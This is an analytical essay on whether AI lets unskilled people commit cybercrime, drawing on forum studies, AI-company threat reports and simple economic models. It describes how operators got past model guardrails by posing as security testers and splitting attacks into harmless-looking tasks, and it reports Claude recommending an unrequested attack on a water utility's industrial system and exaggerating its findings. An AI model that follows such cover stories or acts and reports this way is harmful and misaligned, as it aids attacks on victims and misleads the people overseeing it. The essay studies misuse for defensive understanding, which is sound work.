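Hindsight is another problem, because whatever changed just before a crime spread looks like the cause. The Zeus kit seems to explain the spread of botnets, but people would have forgotten a kit that failed, and no historian would ask why it made no difference. Hindsight can also make skill seem less important than it was. Someone who has seen teenagers rent a botnet may assume that running one was always easy.

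Anderson and colleagues designed their framework to explain why some cybercrimes fail as well as why others succeed. A fair test of the labour explanation would also include the failures. Researchers could take all the attacks that conference papers and threat reports predicted in a given year, before anyone knew which would spread, and follow them for a decade. They would record who could carry out each attack, whether anyone tried, and why those who tried gave up. The labour explanation would gain strong support from an attack that earned money for the few people able to do it but never spread beyond them. An attack that skilled offenders tried and abandoned as unprofitable would count against it.

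## What offenders on underground forums did with AI, November 2022 to July 2026

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, security researchers warned that it would let people without technical knowledge write malware. If a lack of skill had kept those people out of crime, they should soon have produced working tools and told one another about it. Researchers could watch for this as it happened because they were already collecting posts from criminal forums.

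### What people expected in 2023

Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) described three forum posts in which offenders showed what they had made with ChatGPT. It concluded that many of the criminals using ChatGPT had "no development skills at all", though their tools were still basic. Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code* went further, reporting that people with "absolutely no coding experience" could now develop malware. Europol, quoted by ASIS International, warned in March 2023 that code generation was particularly useful to criminals who knew little or nothing about programming.

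The three posts did not support such a strong conclusion, because none of the posters was clearly a newcomer whom ChatGPT had brought into crime. The first had made a program that copied files from a victim's computer, but he had shared hacking tools before and seemed to be teaching others. The second, who called himself USDoD, said that his file-encrypting script was the first he had written, but he already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. The third had produced code that looked up cryptocurrency prices for a dark net market.

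Other experts thought criminals would make little use of AI. In Axios' *Cybercriminals won't become AI experts overnight*, from May 2023, John Dwyer of IBM said that criminals wanted the quickest way to make money, and that AI did not yet offer it. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos argued that they would have to train their own models to benefit fully, and that few hackers were also data scientists. Wisniewski's argument applies the labour explanation to AI itself, whereas Dwyer's is about profit. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency expected "a bunch of examples" of criminals using AI successfully within a year.

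### Reading the forums

Hughes and colleagues tested these expectations with CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The forums cover hacking as well as stolen accounts, video game cheating, romance scams and schemes for easy money.

The researchers searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it). They kept all 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these had little to do with AI, because the terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", and one match was enough to include a whole thread.

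The researchers then picked 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the subjects that a statistical model had found. A language model selected 2,603 more that seemed to concern coding with AI. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads, and one of them read over 20,000 further discussions.

The language model also sorted threads by content and put 106 in a category for offenders overcoming a barrier with AI. That count would be directly relevant to the labour explanation, but the researchers found these labels almost always wrong and did not use them. The model's selection of threads also exaggerated how much forum members talked about AI coding. The study's main findings therefore depend on the researchers' own reading of the threads, which other people might interpret differently.

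An update extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads. The additional threads arrived at about four times the earlier monthly rate, though changes in what the archive collected could explain part of this increase. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, so their findings for 2026 are based on less evidence than their earlier ones.

### Novices, coders and ready-made scripts

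Until the end of 2025, beginners got little out of AI coding tools. Forum members explained that someone who does not understand code cannot tell which part has failed, or even ask the model to fix it. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with AI, another replied that such malware would give a security analyst only an hour's work a day.

Beginners also had an easier option than generating malware with AI, because the forums were full of scripts that other people had written and tested. Some were for sale, and others were free because they no longer worked as well. Long before ChatGPT, these ready-made tools had made up for much of the skill beginners lacked, so a model that wrote simple malware offered them something they could already get. Many also wanted the company and recognition of other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them.

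People who could already program found AI more useful. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts to list his emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most such stories came from lawful jobs or hobbies. In criminal projects, AI mainly helped with general programming and saved people from looking up error messages online. The researchers saw no credible account of forum members using AI to find new vulnerabilities or make malware meaningfully better, although investigators have documented AI-run attacks elsewhere.

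Before 2026, forum members said almost nothing about using agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to run booters or botnets. This is surprising, because booters had so much trouble keeping people to manage their servers. The researchers had expected to find at least some guides or services for using agents this way.

### "Dark AI"

The press paid much attention to "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Forum members asked for free access to products such as WormGPT and speculated about the future of hacking. They seldom reported making anything useful with these products, and people who had tried them said the chatbots needed expert guidance to produce working code. Interest declined from early 2024.

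The apparent developers of one product closed it and complained about the publicity. They said it did nothing an unrestricted ChatGPT could not do and ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model. ThreatDown (2026) also found that criminal models trained from scratch were extremely rare. Most dark AI products were either mainstream models under another name or scams in which the seller took the money and delivered nothing. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) similarly describes criminals trading tools, prompts and access to models instead of building their own.

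Buyers of dark AI, like buyers of stolen cards, cannot judge the product before paying. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products in 50 forum conversations from 2025, and 21 of them came up only once or twice. Some buyers feared that the seller had built in a way to steal the data they collected. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could flood the market with fake products to destroy trust, but dishonest sellers seem to be doing this already, as in carding. But new products still appear. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported another subscription service in September 2026.

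### Bots, spam and romance fraud

AI made a clearer difference to schemes that required no hacking. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that earned advertising money, to write ebooks, and to run fake social media accounts. These schemes had relied on automation for years because each article or account earned little. The AI versions often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and people still had to edit the text and make it seem human.

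In Herley's terms, AI lowered C, the average cost of an attempt, so schemes with a very small average gain could become profitable. But many people adopted the same methods at once. One forum member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a scheme for creating a fake influencer, 4,995 would fail. Website owners also lost visitors to chatbots and to the AI summaries in Google's search results, and many responded by producing even more pages.

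Romance fraud changed in a similar way. One offender said he answered victims in a cloned voice and occasionally appeared on live video with a false face. Others complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead, or had become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. Some advised going back to slower, personal conversations and charging more for them. Once anyone could produce convincing messages, victims' attention and trust were scarcer than the labour of writing to them.

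Hughes and colleagues found little first-hand discussion of using voice cloning or fake video to defraud companies. They suspect that the groups doing this are more professional and do not discuss it on open forums.

### Guardrails as friction

Guardrails are the training, filters and account monitoring by which AI companies hinder harmful use. Early in the study period, forum members had some success getting around them. From late 2024 they complained that effective methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to free models that ran on their own computers, but these were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave worse results.

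Guardrails probably hinder beginners most. A programmer can ask for ordinary code that raises no suspicion and write the criminal part without help. A beginner needs help with the criminal part too, and cannot easily tell whether a weaker model's answer is wrong. Guardrails also make it hard to expand a criminal business, because a method of bypassing them that stops working every few days needs constant attention.

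Image generators provide a rough comparison. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude pictures of women for $1 each, or $75 for 90, so at least some customers found it easier to pay than to make the pictures themselves. In early 2026, ordinary users could use the image generator built into the social network X to make sexualised pictures of real people, and the abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well guardrails work. A falling price would be hard to interpret, though, because competition between sellers could also cause it.

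Complaints on the forums show that guardrails got in people's way, but not how many crimes the guardrails prevented. Anyone with a reliable way around them had good reason to keep quiet about it. Beginners also faced other obstacles, and still struggled to make working tools with models that had no guardrails.

### From January 2026

Forum members began using AI for coding on a large scale in January 2026, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. They used it mainly for the ordinary programming behind illegal businesses. It still worked well only for people with considerable expertise, and beginners complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Complaints that AI-written projects were hard to maintain also became much more common.

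If this counts as routine use, it began a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. A shortage of criminal specialists does not explain the delay well, because lawful software companies adopted the same tools at about the same time. Offenders seem to have waited for a better mainstream product, as most of them did with encrypted messaging.

Easier programming did not bring most of these people more money. A typical thread began with someone announcing a finished program and continued with complaints that nobody would pay for it. Software sellers reported falling prices and less freelance work. If programming had been what was holding these members back, making it easier should have led to more profitable crime, but they still lacked customers or a workable scheme. The threads may understate how many people profited from AI, because those who did would have had less reason to post.

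Some members also began using agents, mostly to do dull administration and run bots. This could eventually ease the shortage of people willing to manage booters and forums.

The security company Sophos found considerable scepticism about AI on criminal forums in November 2023. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a slight shift. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, from June 2026, reports more offers since January to hire or work with people who could put AI to criminal use, but does not say how many. Forum members also asked one another for help with everything from basic set-up to criminal techniques. In Rogers's terms, they had decided to adopt AI but were stuck at putting it to use, the stage at which a lack of skill should stop people. The offers suggest that some offenders needed a new kind of specialist before they could use AI, which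 others had expected to replace specialists.

Existing specialists worried about their income. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes a forum user who complained that AI would take money from people who wrote malware by hand and make the products worse. If AI were replacing malware authors, their pay should fall relative to the pay of equally trusted people in other criminal jobs. Kaspersky's figures show no fall in developers' pay up to June 2025, but they end before AI coding became common on the forums and include web developers as well as malware authors.

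### A surge in advertisements

Security companies describe a much faster change. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five markets. Trellix, another security company, says sellers moved from experiments to regular business in the first half of 2026, with price tiers, customer support and updates.

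These findings are compatible with the CrimeBB study, because an advertisement does not show that anyone uses the product. A 39-fold increase in two months is probably too fast to reflect use alone, and a few sellers could have caused much of it by posting repeatedly. Benoît Dupont also says in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* that "advertising does not mean adoption". He would still track the share of criminal products advertised as using AI, as an early sign that offenders are moving beyond experiments.

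Collier, a researcher on the CrimeBB study, advises companies "don't panic yet" in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*. He is more worried about businesses adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill. That would increase the number of people capable of carrying out attacks, even if no beginners learned to program using AI.

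### Doubts on more selective forums

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB. Dupont and colleagues also covered forums that vet their members, such as Exploit, using data from the security company Flare Systems.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | January to July 2025 |
| Forums | Open to anyone | 21, from beginners' forums to vetted ones |
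| Threads found by the search | 175,290 | 12,707 |
| Threads analysed by reading | 3,203, plus 575 for the update | 163 |
| Where AI seemed most useful | Bots, spam and romance fraud | Scams and deceiving people |
| State of adoption | Common for coding from 2026, mainly useful to skilled people | Still experimental |

Dupont and colleagues reviewed software-written summaries of all 12,707 threads and selected the 163 conversations, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They left out threads about pornographic images, supposedly profitable cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. They rated 39.9 percent of the conversations as low in technical level, 28.2 percent as medium and 31.9 percent as high, so experts as well as beginners were interested in AI.

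Concerns about AI made up 17.6 percent of the material the researchers coded, and half of these were doubts about its usefulness. Members complained that models invented functions that did not exist and could not handle complex hacking tasks. Some were annoyed by the growing number of chatbot-written forum posts. A few refused to use AI. One member argued that malware required original thinking, then wondered whether he was only trying to protect his job.

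Members also worried about getting caught. They believed that AI companies kept records of conversations and cooperated with the police, so they warned one another to leave out names and other confidential details. Criminal chatbots seemed no safer, because the owner might be a thief or a police officer. Better programming skills would not have removed this fear, which was reasonable given that the FBI had secretly run ANOM, an encrypted phone service used by criminals.

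Dupont and colleagues conclude that only a small core of innovators was using AI seriously in the first half of 2025. They attribute this to distrust, fear of surveillance, the many worthless products, and the lack of the investment and marketing that speed up adoption in lawful business.

Some forum members advertised or discussed using AI for work that criminals had rarely been able to buy from strangers. Sellers advertised systems that could phone victims and hold a conversation, and members discussed agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. *Plug and Prey?* had found neither callers nor ransomware customer support for sale. AI could turn both jobs into products because a model can adapt to each victim without a long relationship between buyer and seller. The evidence so far is mostly advertisements and plans. Sophos also saw some favourable reviews of voice bots,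 but the sellers could have written them.

### What forum posts cannot settle

Both studies may have missed offenders who use AI successfully. Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups, and much of the conversation may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. Dupont and colleagues saw some vetted forums, but they note that people keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. They add that an unknown number of posts come from security analysts posing as criminals.

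Hughes and colleagues reply that useful criminal techniques normally create a trade in tools, guides and technical help, which would show up on the forums. This argument is convincing for products like Zeus, whose author needed customers, but less so for a ransomware group that uses AI in its own attacks and has nothing to sell. The study also found that threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and the researchers think people discussed the methods less because the methods had begun to work. The silence about malware is somewhat different, since no early wave of success stories came before it.

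The forums have also changed since July 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that discussion of AI agents rose by 67 percent and that a seller was offering an autonomous hacking tool. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which criminals let agents carry out attacks.

Even a complete record of forum posts would not show whether a lack of ability or a lack of need had prevented a surge in crime. If AI could do everything a malware author does, but beginners already had all the malware they could use, there would be no surge and little excitement on the forums. There would also be no surge if beginners urgently needed malware authors but the code AI wrote for them kept failing. The University of Strathclyde favours a lack of ability in its summary of the CrimeBB study, saying that many offenders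 lack the specialist skills, time or resources to turn AI into new criminal capabilities. But the study also argues that technical skill matters little to most cybercrime, which would mean that few offenders needed AI's technical help.

A lack of skill probably held back some offenders but not others. Beginners who complained that they could not get AI to work lacked a skill they wanted, while the owners of finished programs that nobody would buy needed something else. A better test would use tasks for which criminals cannot buy a ready-made tool, such as writing web injects, the code that alters banks' pages. If people who had never been able to write web injects began making and using them with AI, a lack of skill must have been holding them back.

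## Cases and tests in which AI did a specialist's work, 2025 and 2026

Offenders who profit from AI have little reason to discuss it on forums, but the company that runs the model can often see what they asked it to do. Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of criminals and government hackers who used AI in their attacks. These accounts mostly cover cases that investigators thought important, and it is often unclear what the attackers could have done without AI.

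### Replacing colleagues, or replacing skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, occasionally more.

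The operator was probably not a beginner, because they gave the agent a file of preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one sophisticated person could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated people, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By comparison, Conti employed four people just to gather intelligence from public sources. AI mainly replaced colleagues the operator might otherwise have needed. Anthropic banned the accounts. It listed the extortion demands but no payments, so the case does not show whether the extortion made money.

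A ransomware seller in Britain seems to have had none of the skill needed to write it. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised on dark web forums, charging $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a full kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a program that hid malware from antivirus software. Anthropic concluded from the seller's use of Claude that they could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without its help.

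This is what the labour explanation predicts, but heavy use of a model is weak evidence that the user lacks skill. Another malware developer in the same report knew Windows well and still relied on Claude to write the code. Anthropic names no buyers or victims of the British seller. Strangers could already buy ransomware on anonymous markets by 2017, so the seller joined an existing trade.

North Korea's remote workers come closer to a test of whether a lack of skill was the limit. The country places people in technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and FBI assessments cited by Anthropic say this brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. North Korea used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which Anthropic thinks limited how many it could send out. By 2025, Anthropic was finding workers who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional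 email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept engineering jobs. About 80 percent of their use of Claude looked like work for an employer.

The state already had willing people and apparently lacked only trained ones. If a lack of training was what limited the number of workers, that number should have risen quickly once Claude could do their jobs, but Anthropic gives no figures from before and after. Anthropic may also overestimate the share of workers who can't program, because those who can need Claude less and are harder to spot in its records.

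### Ten minutes of human review

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The group got into a handful of the organisations. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

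People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Those few minutes may have required most of the skill. Claude often exaggerated its results, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery, so someone had to know which results to believe. Beginners on the forums had the same trouble when AI-written code failed. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale, but the group it caught was professional and well funded, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

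### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company describes these as its most notable cases, not typical misuse. The table describes five of them. In the skill column, "unclear" means that the account does not separate what the person knew from what Claude supplied.

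| Operator | Skill | What AI did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | Unclear | Helped attack a previously unknown flaw in website software, and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose the targets and published the data | Got into at least 14 of 42 organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Mixed | Searched for exposed passwords, explored networks and copied data | Set the goals and extorted victims | One breach exposed about 200 customers of a software provider |
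| Chinese-speaking group with two computing undergraduates | Trained | Looked for flaws in security products day and night | Ran the programme and took part in break-ins | Took data from or entered at least three of about 50 targets |
| Russian espionage group | Expert | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Adjusted the automated system and directed attacks | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight |
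| Chinese studio that ran fraudulent dating apps | Professional | Wrote messages as more than 4,700 invented people | Made live video calls | Reached at least 25,000 users in two weeks |

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The Russian spies, the Chinese students and the app studio are poor evidence for this, since all of them had relevant training. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

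The ShinyHunters affiliates are better evidence. They often did not understand the networks they had entered and left the details to the model. One of the operators also made basic mistakes, such as revealing the address of a server used in the attacks. Yet in one attack they went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Ransomware affiliates commonly kept 80 percent of the ransom for similar work, so a model that can do it replaces an expensive specialist.

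The Russian group automated a tedious job that criminals had found hard to do without. Conti paid staff to check about every four hours whether antivirus software recognised its malware. The Russian group's AI agents ran such checks themselves, rewrote any program that was detected, and tested it again until it passed. If ordinary criminals could do the same, losing a malware author might hurt them much less than it hurt customers of the Blackhole kit. But a very capable group built this system, and its members still had to adjust it.

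In the dating app fraud, the work left to people required little skill. The studio hired gig workers, roughly one for every three invented people, and mixed their profiles in with the fake ones. The workers followed users on social media and appeared on live video, which persuaded users that the app was genuine. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or more than 90 per known user. The studio no longer needed thousands of people to write messages, but it still needed some to appear on video.

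Criminals also tried to automate the opening of accounts, which launderers had found difficult. A Russian-speaking criminal who stole hotel booking data used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and get them through identity checks. The same criminal built fake verification pages, where victims unknowingly completed a real identity check on the criminal's behalf. Stolen identities were evidently still useful even with a model available. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the scheme produced or how much money passed through them.

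Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results across its cases. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. The company argues that AI has lowered the cost of an attack while leaving the possible reward about the same. That can lead to more attacks even if nobody new takes up crime, as with the spam schemes on the forums.

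### The first AI-built exploit for an unknown flaw

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Finding such flaws had been work for a few experts. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described AI's benefits to attackers in late 2025 as productivity gains in research, deception and malware development. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI.

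The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular program for managing computer systems, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Several criminal groups or individuals were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which fixed it. Google thinks this may have stopped the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably hindered them.

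Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, and does not think it was one of Google's own models. The exploit code contained long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, as AI-written code often does. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are better at noticing than older scanning tools.

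Google Threat Intelligence Group calls these cybercriminals "prominent", so they were not newcomers either. Most often, though, it found attackers using AI as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems.

In another case, AI supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* describes someone who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in early 2026 to break into several Mexican government organisations. Inside the network of a water utility in Monterrey, Claude found a system that controlled industrial equipment, identified it as important and recommended attacking it, although nobody had asked it to look for one. The attacker had never worked with such systems. But the attack on the utility failed, and the attacker may have been experienced at breaking into ordinary networks.

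### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of how common such cases are because its sample is larger. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and uses a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what each user asked for.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 67 percent used Claude to develop malware, and 65 percent used it to disguise files or code, so most were getting help with something they could probably have bought. Only 54 users, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

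Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample does not represent everyone who misused Claude.

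The finding most relevant to the labour explanation is that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. If AI helped only experts, the relationship should have been much stronger.

The weak correlation could have more mundane explanations, though. Experts need less help, which lowers their score for the model's contribution even when they do more damage. They may also be better at avoiding a ban. And the score measures how worrying an account looked, because Anthropic usually cannot see whether an attack succeeded. Following low-skill users for several months and counting how many broke into anything would be more informative.

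### What a novice gains from a model

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with the other tools available. Researchers can measure it in a controlled experiment by randomly assigning some novices to use a model and others to use only ordinary internet access. A third group, made up of experts, shows how much skill the task normally takes. Crime reports cannot measure uplift directly, because nobody knows how the same offender would have done without the model.

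Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and the task is to break into a practice network. Ten novices succeed with the internet alone, 25 succeed with a model, and 40 experts succeed without one. The uplift is 15 people out of 50, or 30 percentage points. Because 30 more experts than unaided novices succeeded, the model has closed half the gap between them:

(25 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.5

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a high score by a model working alone is not the same as uplift. A novice may give the model poor instructions or stop when it makes a mistake. If a test is used to forecast crime, the comparison group should also have the tools that criminals can already buy, since a beginner with a rented botnet can do far more than one with a search engine.

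The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured what a model could do by itself. According to ThreatDown, the test simulated a 32-step takeover of a company network that would take human professionals about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every step. Very few of the banned users had asked for this kind of work inside a network. Anthropic has since released newer Mythos models, so the result is out of date as a measure of the best available.

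Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training had used Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight. This is closer to a test of novices, but it does not measure uplift because there was no comparison group of similar engineers using other tools. Engineers also know far more about software than most of the beginners on criminal forums.

The 2026 cases show what offenders did with weaker models than the best ones available to researchers. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos or the related Fable models, which have stronger safeguards. The hotel booking thief attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time.

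### The price of an expert's work

Criminals could also use a model to get expertise that they cannot hire. Suppose that no expert who can find a certain kind of flaw will work for a criminal group, but a skilled member of the group can find such a flaw by guiding a model, at a cost of $100,000. That figure is invented, but it would have paid an average employee on Conti's salary list for 55 months. A beginner could not afford it, but a group that earns tens of millions of dollars a year easily could. The group would still earn nothing from the flaw unless potential victims used the affected product.

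Some criminals use AI models through stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such people may find it harder to get access to a good model than to get the money for it, and a stolen key works only until its owner notices and cancels it.

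Expertise is probably easiest to replace where a computer can test the result. The Chinese-speaking group's system wrote code to attack a suspected flaw, tried it on a laboratory copy of the product, and revised it until it worked. According to Anthropic, one such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

A model can test an exploit and discard it if it fails, but nobody can test other parts of a crime, such as the choice of victim, in a laboratory. In Anthropic's cases, people chose the victims themselves. Models also have weaknesses in technical work. Google Threat Intelligence Group says they are good at noticing contradictions in a program's logic but struggle with the complicated access rules in large companies' software.

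A criminal may also accept much less reliable work than a lawful employer. A software company needs nearly every program it sells to work, but the French-speaking activist stole a large amount of data despite failing to get into as many as 28 of 42 organisations. Models could therefore replace some criminal specialists before lawful ones, at least where the criminal loses little by failing and is not arrested for it.

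### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They expect the most advanced models to exceed what industry anticipates within months.

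The statement gives no cases or figures, so it adds little public evidence about whether beginners are committing crimes they could not commit before. The agencies may know of attacks they cannot discuss. But "months" refers to how soon powerful models will change attack and defence, and the statement does not forecast how many new criminals there will be. Schneier on Security calls it more measured than some of the headlines about it.

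Its advice is to fix known flaws faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access, and prepare for a breach. The agencies admit that none of this is new. The advice would help whether AI brings in beginners or makes existing criminals faster. Fixing flaws quickly matters most against faster criminals, because a skilled attacker who can build an exploit in hours has more time to use it before a slow organisation installs the fix.

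### Why the forums could stay quiet

Serious cases can exist while most forum members get little out of AI. Suppose that one in a thousand offenders who try AI carries out a serious attack with it. If 200,000 offenders try it, there will be 200 serious attacks, enough to account for many company reports. A researcher who read 3,203 threads, the number in the main CrimeBB analysis, would expect to find about three of the attackers, even if each thread came from a different offender and every attacker wrote about the attack.

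Another difference is that the forum studies included many people who wanted to get into crime, whereas the company reports mostly describe people already capable of it. Their findings about skill are more alike than they first appear, since most of the impressive cases involved the kind of expertise that forum members needed to get much out of AI coding.

The timing roughly matches too. Forum members took up AI coding on a large scale in January 2026, and Anthropic's accounts of highly automated crime by small groups and individuals come mainly from the months that followed. Beginners on the forums in 2024 used much weaker tools, so their failures do not contradict what the ShinyHunters affiliates managed in 2026.

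AI companies cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers, so an offender who used such a model would not appear in Anthropic's records. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose labels suggested that someone had removed the guardrails, with about 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most of those downloads may have been harmless, and automated systems can download the same model many times.

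Forum researchers can even see an AI-assisted crime without recognising it. The British ransomware seller advertised on Dread, CryptBB and Nulled, where researchers could have read the posts. But customers wanted ransomware that worked and had little reason to care who or what had written it. If the advertisements did not mention AI, a search for words such as "Claude" or "GPT" would have missed them, and the seller would have looked like any other malware author.

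## Forecasting AI misuse when specialists can be replaced

Most criminals took about 25 years to adopt encrypted messaging, and carding became an ordinary trade about five years after online shops began taking cards. An average of such lags is a good guide to how long AI crime will take to spread only if whatever delayed criminals before still delays them. If they lacked specialists, a model that does the specialists' work removes the cause of the delay, and the old lag overestimates how long adoption will take. The old lag is still informative if offenders were waiting for something a model doesn't supply, such as victims who could buy bitcoin.

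Suppose a crime took eight years to spread. Somebody sold the software after five years, and enough victims were online three years later. If a model can write the software for a similar crime, the forecaster should expect a lag of about three years, provided the wait for victims began only once the software was on sale. If victims needed the full eight years to come online anyway, the shortage of programmers delayed nothing and a model would save no time.

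*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, presents it as settled that skilled labour is the main constraint on the number of attacks and that AI is removing this constraint. It therefore predicts more frequent and larger attacks. The history supports this reasoning reasonably well for botnets, but much less well for card fraud or money laundering.

### The smallest capacity

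Offenders can complete a crime only as often as its tightest step allows. If the required steps can handle c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ crimes a month, then

completed crimes = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Take a fraud group whose specialists can prepare 10 thefts a month and whose launderers can cash out 15. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Specialist work | Cash-out | Completed crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
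| Before the model | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| A model does the specialists' work | 200 | 15 | 15 |
| Cash-out doubles as well | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Cash-out doubles, but there is no model | 10 | 30 | 10 |

A twentyfold gain in one step raises the total only from 10 crimes a month to 15. A forecaster who multiplied the original 10 by 20 would predict 200, more than 13 times the true figure.

The model also changes which partners are valuable. An extra launderer would have added nothing before, but now each extra cash-out allows one more theft. The group will therefore pay launderers more, and higher fees may attract new ones. This makes the limit of 15 a better guide to the first few months than to the fifth year, although trusted launderers are slow to replace.

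Some crimes, such as spying and sabotage, have no cash-out step because the goal is the data or the damage itself. If laundering is what limits theft, a model that replaces technical specialists should increase spying and sabotage more than it increases theft.

According to Hughes and colleagues, many criminal businesses cannot grow until offenders automate dull jobs such as cashing out, administration and customer management. A model that only writes malware does not automate these jobs.

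### Victims who become worth attacking

Cheaper attacks can increase crime even when no new offender appears. Herley's profit condition still applies, and an attacker's average gain depends on how well victims defend themselves. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition as

b × (1 − p) > c

where b is the gain from a successful attack, p is the chance that the defender blocks it, and c is the cost of trying. Attacks therefore stop being profitable once p reaches 1 − c/b.

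Suppose a small company is worth $1,000 to an extortionist, and attacking it takes $400 of a specialist's time. Attacks lose money on average if the company's defences block more than 60 percent of them. If an AI model cuts the cost of an attack to $50, the defences must block more than 95 percent to make attacks unprofitable. When a company blocks 80 percent, an attempt brings in $200 on average, which is a loss at $400 per attempt but a profit at $50, even though the company is no easier to break into.

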